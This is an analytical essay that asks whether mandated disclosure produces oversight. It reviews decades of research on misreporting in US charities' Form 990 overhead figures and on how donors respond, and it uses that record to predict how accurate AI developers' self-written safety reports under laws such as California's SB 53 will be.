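# Does mandated disclosure enable oversight? The record of charity reporting and what it predicts for AI safety reports

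## How is mandated disclosure supposed to produce oversight?

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to publish information, or to give it to a regulator, without a duty to behave differently. A lender, for example, must state the yearly cost of a loan but may still offer an expensive one. American lawmakers have used the technique since at least the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, and they now use it constantly. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) found several hundred such requirements in the statutes of just three states. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) points out that the mandates meet little opposition. This is partly because companies would mostly rather disclose than submit to other kinds of regulation.

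Oversight means that someone outside an organisation can find out what it does, judge it and impose a consequence. Disclosure enables at most the first of these. The judgement and the consequence have to come from other people, such as a customer who leaves, a donor who gives elsewhere, a journalist or a prosecutor.

American charities have filed public financial returns for decades, and researchers have measured much of what followed. For the companies that build the most capable AI models, such duties are new. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws that require these companies to publish safety information, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from AEI, a Washington think tank. California's legislators knowingly chose disclosure over stricter rules. A 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly called the state's bill "very light-touch" and described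 transparency as its means of ensuring safety and accountability. The charity record is one of the better sources of evidence on whether transparency can achieve this.

### Five links

*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes a "demanding 'action cycle'" in which an organisation provides information, people act on it, and the organisation responds to what they do. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of AI data disclosure into gaps of specification, enforcement and impact. Together, these accounts give a sequence of five steps, each of which has failed in at least one case.

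1. Specification: the rule asks for the right thing. Some rules make hospitals disclose certain aspects of patient safety and leave out others. Hospitals under such rules may let the unreported risks grow, or turn away the high-risk patients who would spoil their figures.
2. Accuracy: the organisation reports it truthfully. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up this sampling.
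3. Reading: someone reads the disclosure and understands it. An American who takes out a mortgage receives at least 50 forms at the closing.
4. Action: that person can do something about it. Most AI developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who dislikes the practice has few other places to go.
5. Response: the organisation changes its conduct, and not only its report. After American law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed sesame as an ingredient, because a company ran less risk by over-reporting the allergen than by omitting it.

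All five links can hold. Since 1997 restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the front window. The grade comes from a 100-point checklist, with points deducted for rodent droppings, unsafe food storage and similar problems. Passers-by see the grade when they choose where to eat and can walk on to the next restaurant, and managers know this. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) cites research suggesting that hygiene improved and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. It is important for what follows that a government inspector, rather than the restaurant, fills in the checklist.

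A disclosure rule can mostly fail even when each link in the chain works reasonably well, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each of the five links holds in 80% of cases, independently of the others. All five then hold together in only about 33% of cases (0.8⁵). If each link held 90% of the time, the whole chain would still hold only 59% of the time, and for the chain to reach 80%, each link would have to reach nearly 96%. A single bad link does even more damage. If four links hold 95% of the time and one holds 20% of the time, the chain holds about 16% of the time, and perfecting the four good links would raise that only to 20%.

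The assumption that the links are independent is probably false. If each link holds 80% of the time, the whole chain could hold 80% of the time, with all the failures falling on the same cases, or never, with each failure falling on a different case. A regulator with money and expert staff can strengthen several links at once by writing a better rule, checking the figures and reading them. But when people read the figures and act on them, accuracy can suffer, because a figure that affects where money goes is more worth falsifying than one nobody uses. *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Lecy and Searing, 2014) cites evidence that charities shaded their accounts more as pressure from donors grew, and less as regulators watched more closely.

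Organisations also sometimes change their behaviour before anyone reads what they disclose. Weil and colleagues mention chemical companies that cut their toxic emissions once they had to disclose them, before the press or the public reacted, apparently because managers expected people to read the disclosures. Low readership alone therefore does not show that a disclosure rule has failed.

### Two views of the record

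The scholars who have studied disclosure most broadly fall into two camps. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) belong to the more hopeful one, but even they analysed eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* and found such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". They argue that new information has an effect when it fits into the everyday routines of the people who use it and the organisations that disclose it. Company accounts fit well. Brokers, analysts and fund managers consult them as part of their work, investors buy and sell on their advice, and executives watch the share price, so the reaction reaches the discloser quickly. Nutrition labels fit less well. The policy was aimed at heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, and they used the labels to cut calories without cutting the saturated fat that did the most harm.

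The same group drew on such cases in *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) to set out conditions for disclosure to be worth trying. These include an agreed way to measure the problem, users who are willing and able to choose differently, and disclosers who are able to improve. It must also be acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others. Congress banned leaded petrol, for example, rather than labelling pumps and leaving the choice to drivers, because lead damages children's nervous systems and legislators would not accept that some neighbourhoods should breathe more of it. The group therefore sees disclosure as a complement to other regulation, not a replacement for it. They also want fines for false reports, backed by real enforcement. When they wrote, nobody systematically audited companies' reports of toxic pollution, so the accuracy of the data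 was unknown.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think mandated disclosure itself is at fault. Success, they write, requires "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and readers. They give two reasons why the reading step is so likely to fail. The first is overload, meaning too much information in a single disclosure. The second and more original reason is accumulation, meaning that people face so many disclosures that they could not attend to them all even if each were excellent. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture, which every lawmaker uses more of by adding another disclosure. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's redesigned mortgage form, for example, did well in tests, but borrowers received it in a stack of papers that easily exceeds a hundred pages, and no single agency has the authority to reduce the stack.

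The two professors also think useless disclosure can do harm. A court may refuse to strike down an oppressive contract term because the company disclosed it. Fixed compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. And legislators who have passed a disclosure rule may feel they have dealt with the problem, and so never pass a rule that would solve it.

The camps disagree less about the facts than about what to infer from them. Both have long lists of failures. Fung and his co-authors attribute theirs to design faults, some of them avoidable. Ben-Shahar and Schneider answer that able people have tried every design for decades, and that disclosure would be working by now if it could. One published reply, *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, objects to the standard used to judge disclosure. It distinguishes a static aim, helping people choose among the products already on sale, from a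 dynamic aim, pushing sellers to offer something better. If most buyers ignored a form, that is strong evidence that it failed in its static aim but much weaker evidence that it failed in its dynamic one.

The pessimists' case concerns standard, pre-packaged information for lay people who face an unfamiliar decision, such as a mortgage, prostate surgery or a police interview. Oversight of an organisation relies on a different sort of reader, often a watchdog, meaning an outside body that turns disclosed information into ratings or public criticism. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that watchdogs can get the information without a mandate, and often rely on their own product tests anyway. That is plausible for toasters, which a consumer magazine can buy and test, but much less plausible for a charity's accounts. Lecy and Searing describe how GuideStar, founded in 1996, and Charity Navigator,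 founded in 2002, helped to make charities' tax data easily available to the public. Those data exist in comparable form because the law requires them.

### What charities and AI developers publish

Form 990 is the annual return that most larger tax-exempt organisations in the United States file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Very small organisations send only a brief electronic notice. Anyone may inspect a return for three years, under the rules in the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, although charities other than private foundations may withhold their donors' names.

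Readers of the form usually reduce it to one of two ratios. The overhead ratio is administrative plus fundraising expenses divided by total expenses. The program ratio is spending on the charity's mission divided by total expenses, so the two ratios add up to one. A charity that spends $10 million, including $1.2 million on administration and $800,000 on fundraising, has an overhead ratio of 20% and a program ratio of 80%. Neither ratio measures whether the mission spending did any good; Lecy and Searing call such ratios a "substitute for true measures" of a charity's efficiency. Both also depend on cost allocation, the charity's own decision about whether to count an expense such as a director's salary under programs, administration or fundraising. Several studies have found that misreporting is widespread.

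AI developers publish prose and test results where charities publish accounts. The oldest format is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a record of one or two pages on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The paper called for results to be broken down by group, so that a buyer could see, for instance, whether a face-recognition model made more errors on darker-skinned women. A system card is a longer report, published with a new AI model, on its capabilities, risks, safety tests and safeguards. Recent system cards cover much more than the 2018 proposal. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) records that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covers biological risk, deception and attacks on the model by outside testers, and that Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 includes the model's welfare.

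A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. It applies across models, whereas a system card describes one. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a transparency report when a company releases a new frontier model, which the statute defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

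### Why compare AI developers with charities?

Charities and AI developers share the features that make disclosure difficult. In both cases outsiders cannot observe the quality that matters. A donor who pays for a village well does not drink from it. The user of an AI model can tell whether it writes good code, but not whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, or what the developer's staff saw when they tested for that. Charities and developers also prepare their own figures. A charity's accountants allocate the costs, and a developer's employees choose many of the tests, run them and write up the results. The Los Angeles restaurant grades avoided this arrangement. In both fields, watchdogs evaluate the disclosures for the public. Charity Navigator has a rough counterpart in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose.

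The comparison is also weaker because there are far fewer AI developers than charities. The United States has at least 1.5 million tax-exempt nonprofits, according to The Conversation's *What's a 990 form?*, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. A determined analyst could read every system card, which nobody could do with the charity returns, so overload and accumulation should be less of a problem for expert readers. But a customer who wants to leave a developer has few rivals to choose from, and the statistical methods that expose odd patterns across thousands of charities have few developers to compare.

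AI also changes much faster than charity accounting. A dollar of fundraising cost means roughly what it did ten years ago, while a safety test can become obsolete within months. California's legislators anticipated some of this and ordered a yearly review of the definitions in SB 53. But they could not give AI developers a common unit for reporting, as charities have with dollars.

The largest difference between charity reporting and AI safety reporting is who gets hurt. When a charity misleads donors, they waste their gifts. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Most of the victims might never have used the model. Customers have little reason to punish a developer for a danger that falls mainly on other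 people, so the action link depends on governments far more than it does for charities. By the leaded-petrol test, disclosure alone is poorly suited to such harms.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a republished Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, defends disclosure as a way to generate evidence for later policy when lawmakers know too little to write detailed rules and cannot safely wait. On that view, the legislature is one of the intended readers, and the law could succeed even if no customer ever opened a system card. The charity record should therefore predict most about the accuracy of reports, because charities and AI developers both write their own under pressure, and least about how customers will react.

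## How accurate are the overhead figures that charities report?

Many reported overhead figures are wrong, and nearly all the known errors make the charity look thriftier than it is. Researchers have compared charities' returns with their audited accounts, their websites and the reports of telemarketers they hired, and each comparison found fundraising costs missing from the returns. The share of returns that are wrong is much less certain, because some of the most suspicious-looking figures have an innocent explanation.

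### One charity, six program ratios

A charity can lower its reported overhead by changing how it allocates staff salaries. For example, a hypothetical charity spends $1 million a year, including $100,000 on its director's salary. The director spends 30% of the working week raising money and the rest running programs, so an honest allocation would put $30,000 of the salary under fundraising and $70,000 under programs. If the charity puts the whole salary under programs, the share of its spending reported as program costs rises by three percentage points, and hardly anyone outside the charity could tell.

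Charities have some discretion in how they report the cost of a mailing. Suppose a letter explains the warning signs of a stroke and then asks for a donation. Accounting rules let the charity split the cost between programs and fundraising if the letter meets certain conditions. Otherwise, the whole cost counts as fundraising.

| How the charity books the mailing | Program ratio with 30% of the salary under fundraising | Program ratio with the whole salary under programs |
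|---|---|---|
| All fundraising | 72% | 75% |
| Half fundraising, half programs | 77% | 80% |
| All programs | 82% | 85% |

The correct figure is 72% if the letter does not meet the conditions, and 77% if it does and half is a fair split. At 85%, the charity reports no fundraising costs, although its director spends a day and a half each week on fundraising. The Combined Federal Campaign, a charity drive among US government employees, refused any charity that spent more than 25% on overhead, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns* (2005). At 72%, the invented charity's overhead is 28%, three points over that limit, and reallocating the director's salary is enough to bring it under.

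Charities can also raise their program ratio within the rules. The American Heart Association added printed material on quitting smoking and learning CPR to its fundraising walks, which let it count part of the cost as program spending. The finance magazine CFO (2007) reported that the association's program ratio rose from 73.2% to 78.1% between 2002 and 2005. The return doesn't show how much of that rise came from adding the material, or whether the material helped anyone.

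A third method is to leave out the fundraising cost. Telemarketing firms often keep most of what they collect for a charity. *Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) gives the example of a small charity that spends $90,000 a year before it hires a telemarketer, who collects $25,000 and keeps $18,750. If the charity records only the $6,250 it receives, its program ratio is 69%. The rules require it to record the full $25,000 as income and the telemarketer's share as a fundraising cost, which lowers the ratio to 58%.

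### Counting the zeros

Outsiders cannot check how a director spends the week, so journalists and researchers started with an implausible figure that is easy to spot, a fundraising cost of zero at a charity that raised a lot of money. *Charities' Zero-Sum Filing Game* (Lipman, 2000) reported a count by the Chronicle of Philanthropy for the tax year 1996. More than a quarter of the 4,889 organisations with at least $500,000 in private gifts claimed to have spent nothing on raising them. Together, those 4,889 organisations received over 90% of all the donations that charities reported to the IRS.

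The Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, a five-year study by researchers at the Urban Institute and Indiana University, included much smaller charities. It found that 37% of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in private contributions in 2000 reported no fundraising cost, as did over 18% of those that raised $5 million or more, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. In 2012 the Scripps Howard News Service found that 15,389 of 37,987 groups that had collected at least $1 million, or 41%, reported no fundraising cost (Snyder 2012). The other 22,598 groups spent an average of seven cents for each dollar they raised, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

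These three counts used different thresholds, so they shouldn't be read as a rising trend. Accounts of the Scripps Howard count also differ on whether the $1 million refers to money collected or to the annual budget. If it was the budget, the 41% includes groups that get most of their income from fees and seek few donations. In the Overhead Cost Project's closest comparison group, nonprofits with between $1 million and $5 million in contributions, about a quarter reported zero.

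### Telling a false zero from a true one

A charity that reports zero fundraising costs may be telling the truth, since volunteers may do all the asking or one foundation may send a single large cheque. To show that the figure is false, a researcher needs a second record of the same facts, preferably one written for another purpose.

The Chronicle's reporters telephoned charities, read their audited accounts and searched the filings that three states required from professional fundraisers. The Zoological Society of Cincinnati had reported $19.1 million in donations over three years and no fundraising costs, but it had spent at least $500,000, some of it on a telemarketing company. Trinity University in Texas also reported zero, but the audited accounts it attached to its return showed $960,000 of fundraising costs in a single year.

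Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, ran such checks systematically. Michelle Yetman described them in an interview with Byrne (2024), in *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*. The researchers searched charities' websites for signs of activities that must have cost money. They also obtained audited statements for a sample of charities, and these often showed fundraising expenses where the public return showed none. The audited statements are stronger evidence, because a charity whose website shows that it asked for money might have used volunteers to do so.

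Keating and her co-authors removed that doubt by studying only nonprofits known to have paid for fundraising. Some states make telemarketing firms report how much they collect for each client and how much they pass on. The researchers gathered these reports from eight states for 1995 to 2004, matched them with 4,063 annual returns from 1,382 nonprofits, and applied two tests.

1. Did the nonprofit report less in contributions than its telemarketers had collected, or no fundraising cost at all? If so, it had apparently left the telemarketers' fees out. This was true of 27% of returns.
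2. Among the rest, was the total fundraising cost smaller than the telemarketers' fees alone? If so, the nonprofit had apparently booked some of the fees under another heading. This added another 9% of returns.

The first test misses many nonprofits that left out the fees, because those with large gifts from other sources still pass. An honest nonprofit can also fail if its campaign runs across two financial years. To allow for that, Keating and colleagues compared each year's campaigns with the combined returns for three years, and 14% still failed the first test and 4% the second. They also found 1,024 cases in which telemarketers had collected at least $25,000 in a year for a nonprofit, enough to require a return, but the data contained no return. Some of these groups may have stayed below the filing threshold by recording only the net proceeds.

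Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2008), the published version of the same study, reports that 74% of returns fail to report telemarketing costs properly. The figure is probably higher because the published version also considers whether nonprofits classified the cost as professional fundraising fees, which have their own line on the form. If so, the earlier 36% is the better guide to the accuracy of overhead ratios, because putting a fundraising cost on the wrong fundraising line doesn't change the ratio. Neither figure applies to charities in general, because groups that hire telemarketers are unusual and the sample included police and fire support organisations that are not charities in the strict legal sense.

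### When another organisation pays

The most important innocent explanation for reporting no fundraising cost is that a related organisation bears it. In 2004 Children's Memorial Hospital in Chicago reported more than $37 million in public support and no fundraising cost. A separate nonprofit, the Children's Memorial Foundation, did the fundraising and spent almost $10 million to raise $17 million. Ordinary accounting rules require such a group to publish combined accounts, but the IRS generally requires a return from each legal entity. The hospital's zero was therefore correct, but it would have misled a donor who read only the hospital's return about the cost of fundraising. Of the five links in the disclosure chain, specification failed here.

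*Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting* (Allen, Corradino and McAllister, 2024) used the IRS's sample files to compare charities that received support from related organisations with charities that did not. The supported charities were more likely to report zero or unusually low fundraising costs, and the likelihood rose with the amount of money they received from related organisations. This finding weakens any study that counts every zero as poor reporting. It also complicates the comparison of returns with audited accounts, because accounts for a whole group can include fundraising costs that one member's return correctly omits.

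Differences between fields also suggest that dishonesty doesn't explain every report of zero fundraising expense. Jacobs and Marudas's *Quality of financial disclosures of nonprofit organizations that report zero fundraising expense* examined 8,700 returns for 2000 and 2001, mostly from large nonprofits that had received donations. Zero fundraising expense was reported on 63% of the returns from health organisations and about 16% of those from educational ones. Hospital managers are unlikely to be that much more dishonest than university managers. Hospitals often have separate foundations to raise money for them, and some may not raise money at all.

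Trent Stamp, then president of Charity Navigator, told CFO that some nonprofits used supporting organisations to hide the cost of lavish fundraising events. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many of the reported zeros are explained by affiliates, how many are true and how many are false.

### Carelessness and temptation

Charities seldom make these errors alone. Soon after the Chronicle's count, Case wrote in *Misreporting on 990s Is Poor Form for CPAs* that certified public accountants prepared more than 80% of all Form 990s. Researchers at the Overhead Cost Project studied nine organisations closely, including two that had reported zero fundraising cost. Hager, Pollak and colleagues (2004) found in *The Quality of Financial Reporting by Nonprofits* that both zeros were false and that outside professionals had prepared both returns.

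Wing, Pollak and colleagues describe the two organisations in *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits*. One had a part-time employee who only raised money, yet both its return and its audited accounts reported no fundraising costs. The other's audited accounts included more than $500,000 of fundraising expenses, but a tax specialist at the same audit firm then prepared a return that showed none. Nobody inside the organisation had noticed when the researchers asked about it almost a year later.

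Salary allocations were hardly more reliable. Only three of the nine organisations kept records of staff time that were good enough to allocate salaries properly, and only one of the three used its records to do so. Even at that organisation, the fundraiser charged time spent writing grant applications to the programs that the grants would pay for. The other eight counted most employees entirely as program, administrative or fundraising staff, and the remaining employees estimated once a year how they had spent their time.

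Keating and her co-authors concluded that ignorance of accounting explained more of the misreporting than intent to deceive. The nonprofits that left out telemarketing fees were small, with median assets of $255,000, compared with about $3.5 million for the others. Of those with detailed data, only 52% used accrual accounting, which records costs when an organisation incurs them rather than when it pays, compared with 92% of the others. If nonprofits were hiding embarrassing costs, those whose telemarketers kept the largest share of the money raised should have left out the fees most often. They did not, which is the most persuasive evidence for the paper's conclusion.

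Ignorance does not easily explain why virtually all the allocation errors that Hager and colleagues found made overhead look lower, since it should produce errors in both directions. Telemarketing is a partial exception, because a novice who simply records the cheque that arrives will always understate overhead. But a novice allocating salaries should err in both directions. Krishnan and colleagues also found that misreporting was more common where managers had more to gain from it, as measured by how closely their pay and their charity's donations followed the program ratio.

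Carelessness and the temptation to report low overhead probably combine to make the figures inaccurate. If the tax specialist had overstated fundraising costs by $500,000, a donor or board member would very likely have complained within weeks. Understating them hurt nobody at the organisation, and the error went uncorrected for almost a year. Incentives can bias figures in this way without anyone lying, because people look for the mistakes that harm them. Pressure to keep overhead low also leaves some charities with little money for accounting. One accountant told CFO that at many nonprofits the person she trained to keep the books was the receptionist.

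Some people misreport on purpose. The head of a $1.4 million nonprofit in Rhode Island admitted to a Scripps Howard reporter that she kept certain costs out of the fundraising and administrative categories to make her overhead look low. *Understanding and Deterring Misreporting in Nonprofits* (Chan and Zhang, 2021) examined such decisions in an experiment on an online labour platform. Participants chose between a job raising money for a real charity and another job. They were randomly assigned to be offered either less or more for the charity job than for the other one. Those who took the charity job privately learned their charity's true program ratio and could report a higher one to participants who played donors.

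Among managers who cared about the charity's mission, 33% of the lower-paid and 14% of the higher-paid inflated the ratio, according to Texas McCombs' *Why Do Nonprofits Misreport Their Financial Performance?*. Chan's explanation is that people who have given up income for a cause feel entitled to bend the rules for it. But higher pay also attracted people who cared less about the mission, and without penalties the overall level of misreporting was similar at both pay levels.

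The evidence is mixed on whether performance pay encourages misreporting. The charity returns that Krishnan and her co-authors studied suggest that linking pay to the program ratio does encourage it. But in *Cheating for the Cause*, an experiment by Hobson, Sommerfeldt and Wang (2018), performance-based pay made people less willing to misreport for a social mission. People may find it harder to excuse a lie that also enriches them. The experiment involved small decisions by people who were not running charities, so it is better evidence about how people justify misreporting than about how often charities misreport.

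### Ratios that stay the same

Large charities with good accountants rarely make beginners' mistakes, and reporting zero fundraising costs would be too conspicuous. In *Identical ratios*, Ling and Roberts (2024) therefore looked for a less obvious sign, a program ratio that barely changes even when total spending does. They used 17,451 returns filed by 4,063 mostly large nonprofits between 2003 and 2015. They excluded returns with zero fundraising costs and years in which total spending changed by 5% or less. In 23% of the remaining cases, the program ratio moved by less than 0.5%.

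A repeated ratio is suspicious because costs seldom all grow at the same rate. A charity that delivers meals may have fixed office costs, so its program ratio should rise when it feeds more people. If it gives its director a raise and delivers the same number of meals, the ratio should fall. When the ratio stays the same while spending shifts by millions of dollars, somebody may have chosen the ratio first and adjusted the reported expenses to match. Repeated ratios were more common among nonprofits that received government grants and among those whose donations or executive pay had closely followed the ratio in the past. Most of the nonprofits that repeated a ratio appeared to adjust several expense lines at once, chiefly those that require judgement, such as employee benefits, office costs and travel. They seldom adjusted accounting and legal fees, for which the form's instructions leave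 little choice.

The 23% is not an estimate of how many charities manipulate their figures, because ratios can stay close to last year's for other reasons. Some will do so by chance, and a charity that applies the same allocation percentages every year will show little change. Ling and Roberts found a link with incentives among nonprofits that repeated a ratio several times, but not among those that repeated one only once. A repeated ratio is a reason to ask a charity how it calculated the figure, and a stronger reason each year it recurs.

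### What makes the figures more accurate

Audits help mainly with omitted costs. In the telemarketing data, nonprofits subject to an audit were about 34 percentage points less likely to leave the fees out, after allowing for size and other differences. Audits had no detectable effect on whether a nonprofit moved fees into another category. That second result is weak, since nearly all the nonprofits in that test had audits, but it makes sense because an auditor can find a missing payment in a contract or bank statement, while whether a director's lunch with a wealthy supporter was fundraising or program work is a matter of opinion, and often nobody wrote anything down. Wing and his co-authors add that accountants did not consider the method of allocation an important audit issue and did not apply their auditing standards to Form 990.

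The evidence is mixed on whether paid accountants who are not acting as auditors improve reporting. Krishnan and colleagues found that charities that used an outside accountant misreported less, but Keating and colleagues, after controlling for audits, found no effect on whether nonprofits left fees out. Clearer rules may have improved reporting. Krishnan and colleagues found less misreporting after a 1998 accounting standard tightened the treatment of mailings and other activities that combine fundraising with program work.

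Charities' figures tend to be more accurate under several kinds of supervision. *The Effects of Governance on the Accuracy of Charitable Expenses* (Yetman and Yetman, 2012) found that program ratios were more accurate at charities with higher-quality audits, more active boards, lenders who monitored them and stricter regulators. An earlier paper, *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations* (Yetman and Yetman, 2004), found that lenders and major donors were more consistently effective than regulation. It describes the companies that insure nonprofits' bonds and must pay if the nonprofit cannot. Their standard contract gave them access to the nonprofit's books and staff at short notice, and a refusal voided the insurance. An ordinary donor may have a financial reason to check the figures, but has no such access and no penalty to impose.

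Regulation can also change the form that misreporting takes. In the Scripps Howard count, fewer than 30% of groups in Massachusetts reported zero, compared with 63.7% in Idaho, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Massachusetts required audited accounts from nonprofits above a certain size, although the two states' charities may differ in other ways. Yet Ling and Roberts found that charities in strictly regulated states were more likely to repeat the same program ratio. They explain that regulators already knew to look for zeros but had not yet learned to look for ratios that never change.

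Penalties have had little chance to deter misreporting. In 2000, a charity that filed an incomplete return risked a fine of up to $50,000, but Lipman reported that such fines were extremely rare. A former head of the IRS division for exempt organisations said that the agency probably would not notice a zero unless it was already investigating the charity for something else. In Chan and Zhang's experiment, fining the organisation was the better deterrent when managers were paid less, and fining the manager worked better when they were paid more. Ling and Roberts (2023) reviewed the wider literature in *Misleading financial reporting in nonprofit organizations* and found no single remedy for every type of misreporting.

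Much of this evidence is old. Krishnan and her co-authors used data from 1982 to 2001, the telemarketing data end in 2004, and the data on repeated ratios end in 2015. The IRS has required more information on Form 990 since 2008. Accounting standards also require every nonprofit to show in its financial statements how it divided each type of expense among programs, administration and fundraising, starting with financial years that began after 15 December 2017. Auditors must now vouch for that division, which may have made it more accurate. Misreporting had already declined over the ten years of data that Keating and colleagues studied.

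More recent work on another part of the form is less encouraging. Since 2008 charities have had to tick a box if they discovered a significant theft or misuse of their assets, and then explain what happened. Michelle Yetman told Byrne in 2024 that in a sample of charities that had ticked the box, about 5% described something other than theft or misuse, such as the sale of a building. About 20% gave no explanation on the required schedule, and about half left out details that the instructions clearly require.

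## Do donors use the figures that charities disclose?

Some donors use the figures, mostly when someone shows them one as they are deciding whether to give. In experiments, a sentence about overhead in a fundraising letter has more than doubled the number of people who gave. But few donors look up such figures themselves, and very few use them to choose between charities.

### The price of giving

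Economists treat a donor's reaction to overhead much as they treat a shopper's reaction to a price. The price of giving is the amount a donor must give for a charity to spend one dollar on its mission, which is 1 divided by the program ratio (the share of spending that goes to programs). At 20% overhead, the program ratio is 0.8 and the price is $1.25. The price is $1.11 at 10% overhead and $2 at 50%. Weisbrod and Dominguez's 1986 formula, which later researchers adopted, also accounts for tax deductions. A donor who deducts gifts from income taxed at 30% gives up only 70 cents for each dollar donated, so at 20% overhead a dollar of program spending costs that donor 0.70 × $1.25, or about 88 cents.

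People usually buy less of something when its price rises, so economists expected donations to fall as the price of giving rose. This prediction assumes that donors know the price and want to buy program spending. It also treats a charity's average price as the price of the next gift, which is often wrong. If a charity spends $200,000 on its office and $800,000 on meals, its price of giving is $1.25 per dollar of meals. But the office costs the same whether or not another $100 arrives, so nearly all of that $100 can go on meals, and the donor's real price is close to $1. *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?*, Jonathan Meer's review for IZA World of Labor, makes the same point about fundraising. A well-run charity spends on appeals until one more dollar of appeals would bring in only one more dollar. A small gift does not change that point, so it does not increase what the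 charity spends on appeals.

### Do charities with higher overhead receive less?

Some early studies found that charities with higher overhead received significantly less in donations, and others found no relation. Frumkin and Kim (2000), in *Is Efficiency Rewarded in the Contributions Marketplace?*, followed a large sample of nonprofits for 11 years and found that those reporting low administrative costs did no better at raising money than the rest.

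In *When is Administrative Efficiency Associated With Charitable Donations?*, Tinkelman and Mankaney (2007) attribute much of the disagreement among earlier studies to the choice of charities. Many earlier samples included many organisations whose ratios were unreliable or of little use to a donor. Likely examples are a hospital that lives on patients' fees and a charity that reports no fundraising costs because a sister foundation bears them. Tinkelman and Mankaney repeated the earlier studies on established organisations that depended on donations and reported more than trivial administrative and fundraising costs, and generally found that higher overhead went with lower donations. The statistical model also affected the results, but less than the sample did.

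Their choice makes sense, because a ratio can guide donors only where it is meaningful. But it also limits the finding to charities whose donors are most likely to respond, and it requires choosing a cut-off. *Effects of organizational factors* criticises an earlier paper by Tinkelman for arbitrarily treating charities as less reliant on donors if donations made up less than a fifth of their revenue, without testing other cut-offs.

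Another problem with comparing charities is that donations also affect the overhead ratio. A popular charity receives donations without much asking, so its fundraising costs are low. Meer describes two studies that partly avoid this problem. One followed the same charities over time in workplace giving campaigns and found that when a charity's overhead ratio rose, fewer people gave, and they gave less. The other used a website where school teachers ask for money for classroom projects. The site added costs to each request that were unrelated to the project's quality, and donors were still less likely to support projects with relatively high added costs.

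*The impact of online financial disclosure and donations* examined 3,217 nonprofits and found a strong correlation between donations and voluntarily posting Form 990 on the nonprofit's own website, even after allowing for age, size and fundraising costs. This correlation could arise without anyone reading the form. A well-managed charity may be better at both raising money and keeping its website up to date, and one with an embarrassing return has a good reason not to post it.

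### Putting the figures in the letter

An experiment can settle the direction of the effect because the researcher decides who sees the information. In *The Impact of Financial Information and Voluntary Disclosures on Contributions*, Parsons (2003) ran such an experiment by direct mail, adding accounting information to some of the appeals. *Donor Preferences and Charitable Giving* (2016) cites an earlier version of Parsons's work as evidence that donations are higher after financial disclosure. Donors may have given more because they studied the accounts and liked what they found, or because they trusted a charity that was willing to show them.

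The best-known experiment concerns overhead alone. Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy (2014), in *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity*, worked with an education foundation that mailed 40,000 Americans in the spring of 2013. All of them had given to similar causes in the previous five years. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of 10,000. Every letter said that a project cost $20,000 and asked for $20, $50 or $100. The control letter added nothing more. The other three each mentioned a private donor's $10,000, but described its use differently:

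- The "seed" letter said that the donor had already given the campaign $10,000.
- The "match" letter said that the donor would add a dollar for every dollar given, up to $10,000.
- The "overhead" letter said that the donor's $10,000 would cover all the overhead costs of raising the donations.

| Letter | People who gave, out of 10,000 | Total they gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 336 | $8,040 | $23.93 |
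| Seed | 475 | $13,220 | $27.83 |
| Match | 441 | $12,210 | $27.69 |
| Overhead | 855 | $23,120 | $27.04 |

The overhead letter raised nearly three times as much as the control letter and 75% more than the seed letter. Almost all of its advantage over the seed and match letters came from more people donating, since the average gifts were about the same size. Yet the seed and overhead letters offered the project the same financial benefit. A charity that receives $10,000 for postage and salaries can spend $10,000 of its other money on classrooms, so the donors were responding to how the $10,000 was labeled.

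This is strong evidence that people like to give when none of their gift goes to overhead. It is weaker evidence about disclosure, because none of the letters stated the foundation's overhead ratio. Gneezy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully tell whether just mentioning overhead changes what people do. They also could not tell whether the extra money was new or came at the expense of other charities.

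### Waste or personal impact?

Donors might dislike overhead because it suggests that a charity is wasteful or corrupt, or they might want to feel that their own $20 bought a textbook and not mind if someone else pays for the accountant. Gneezy et al. tried to separate these motives in a laboratory experiment with 449 students. Each student chose which of two charities should receive $100, knowing that the researchers would carry out one student's choice. One charity, a youth volunteering group, always had no overhead. The other, charity: water, had an overhead of 0%, 5% or 50%, and some students learned that someone else had already paid that overhead.

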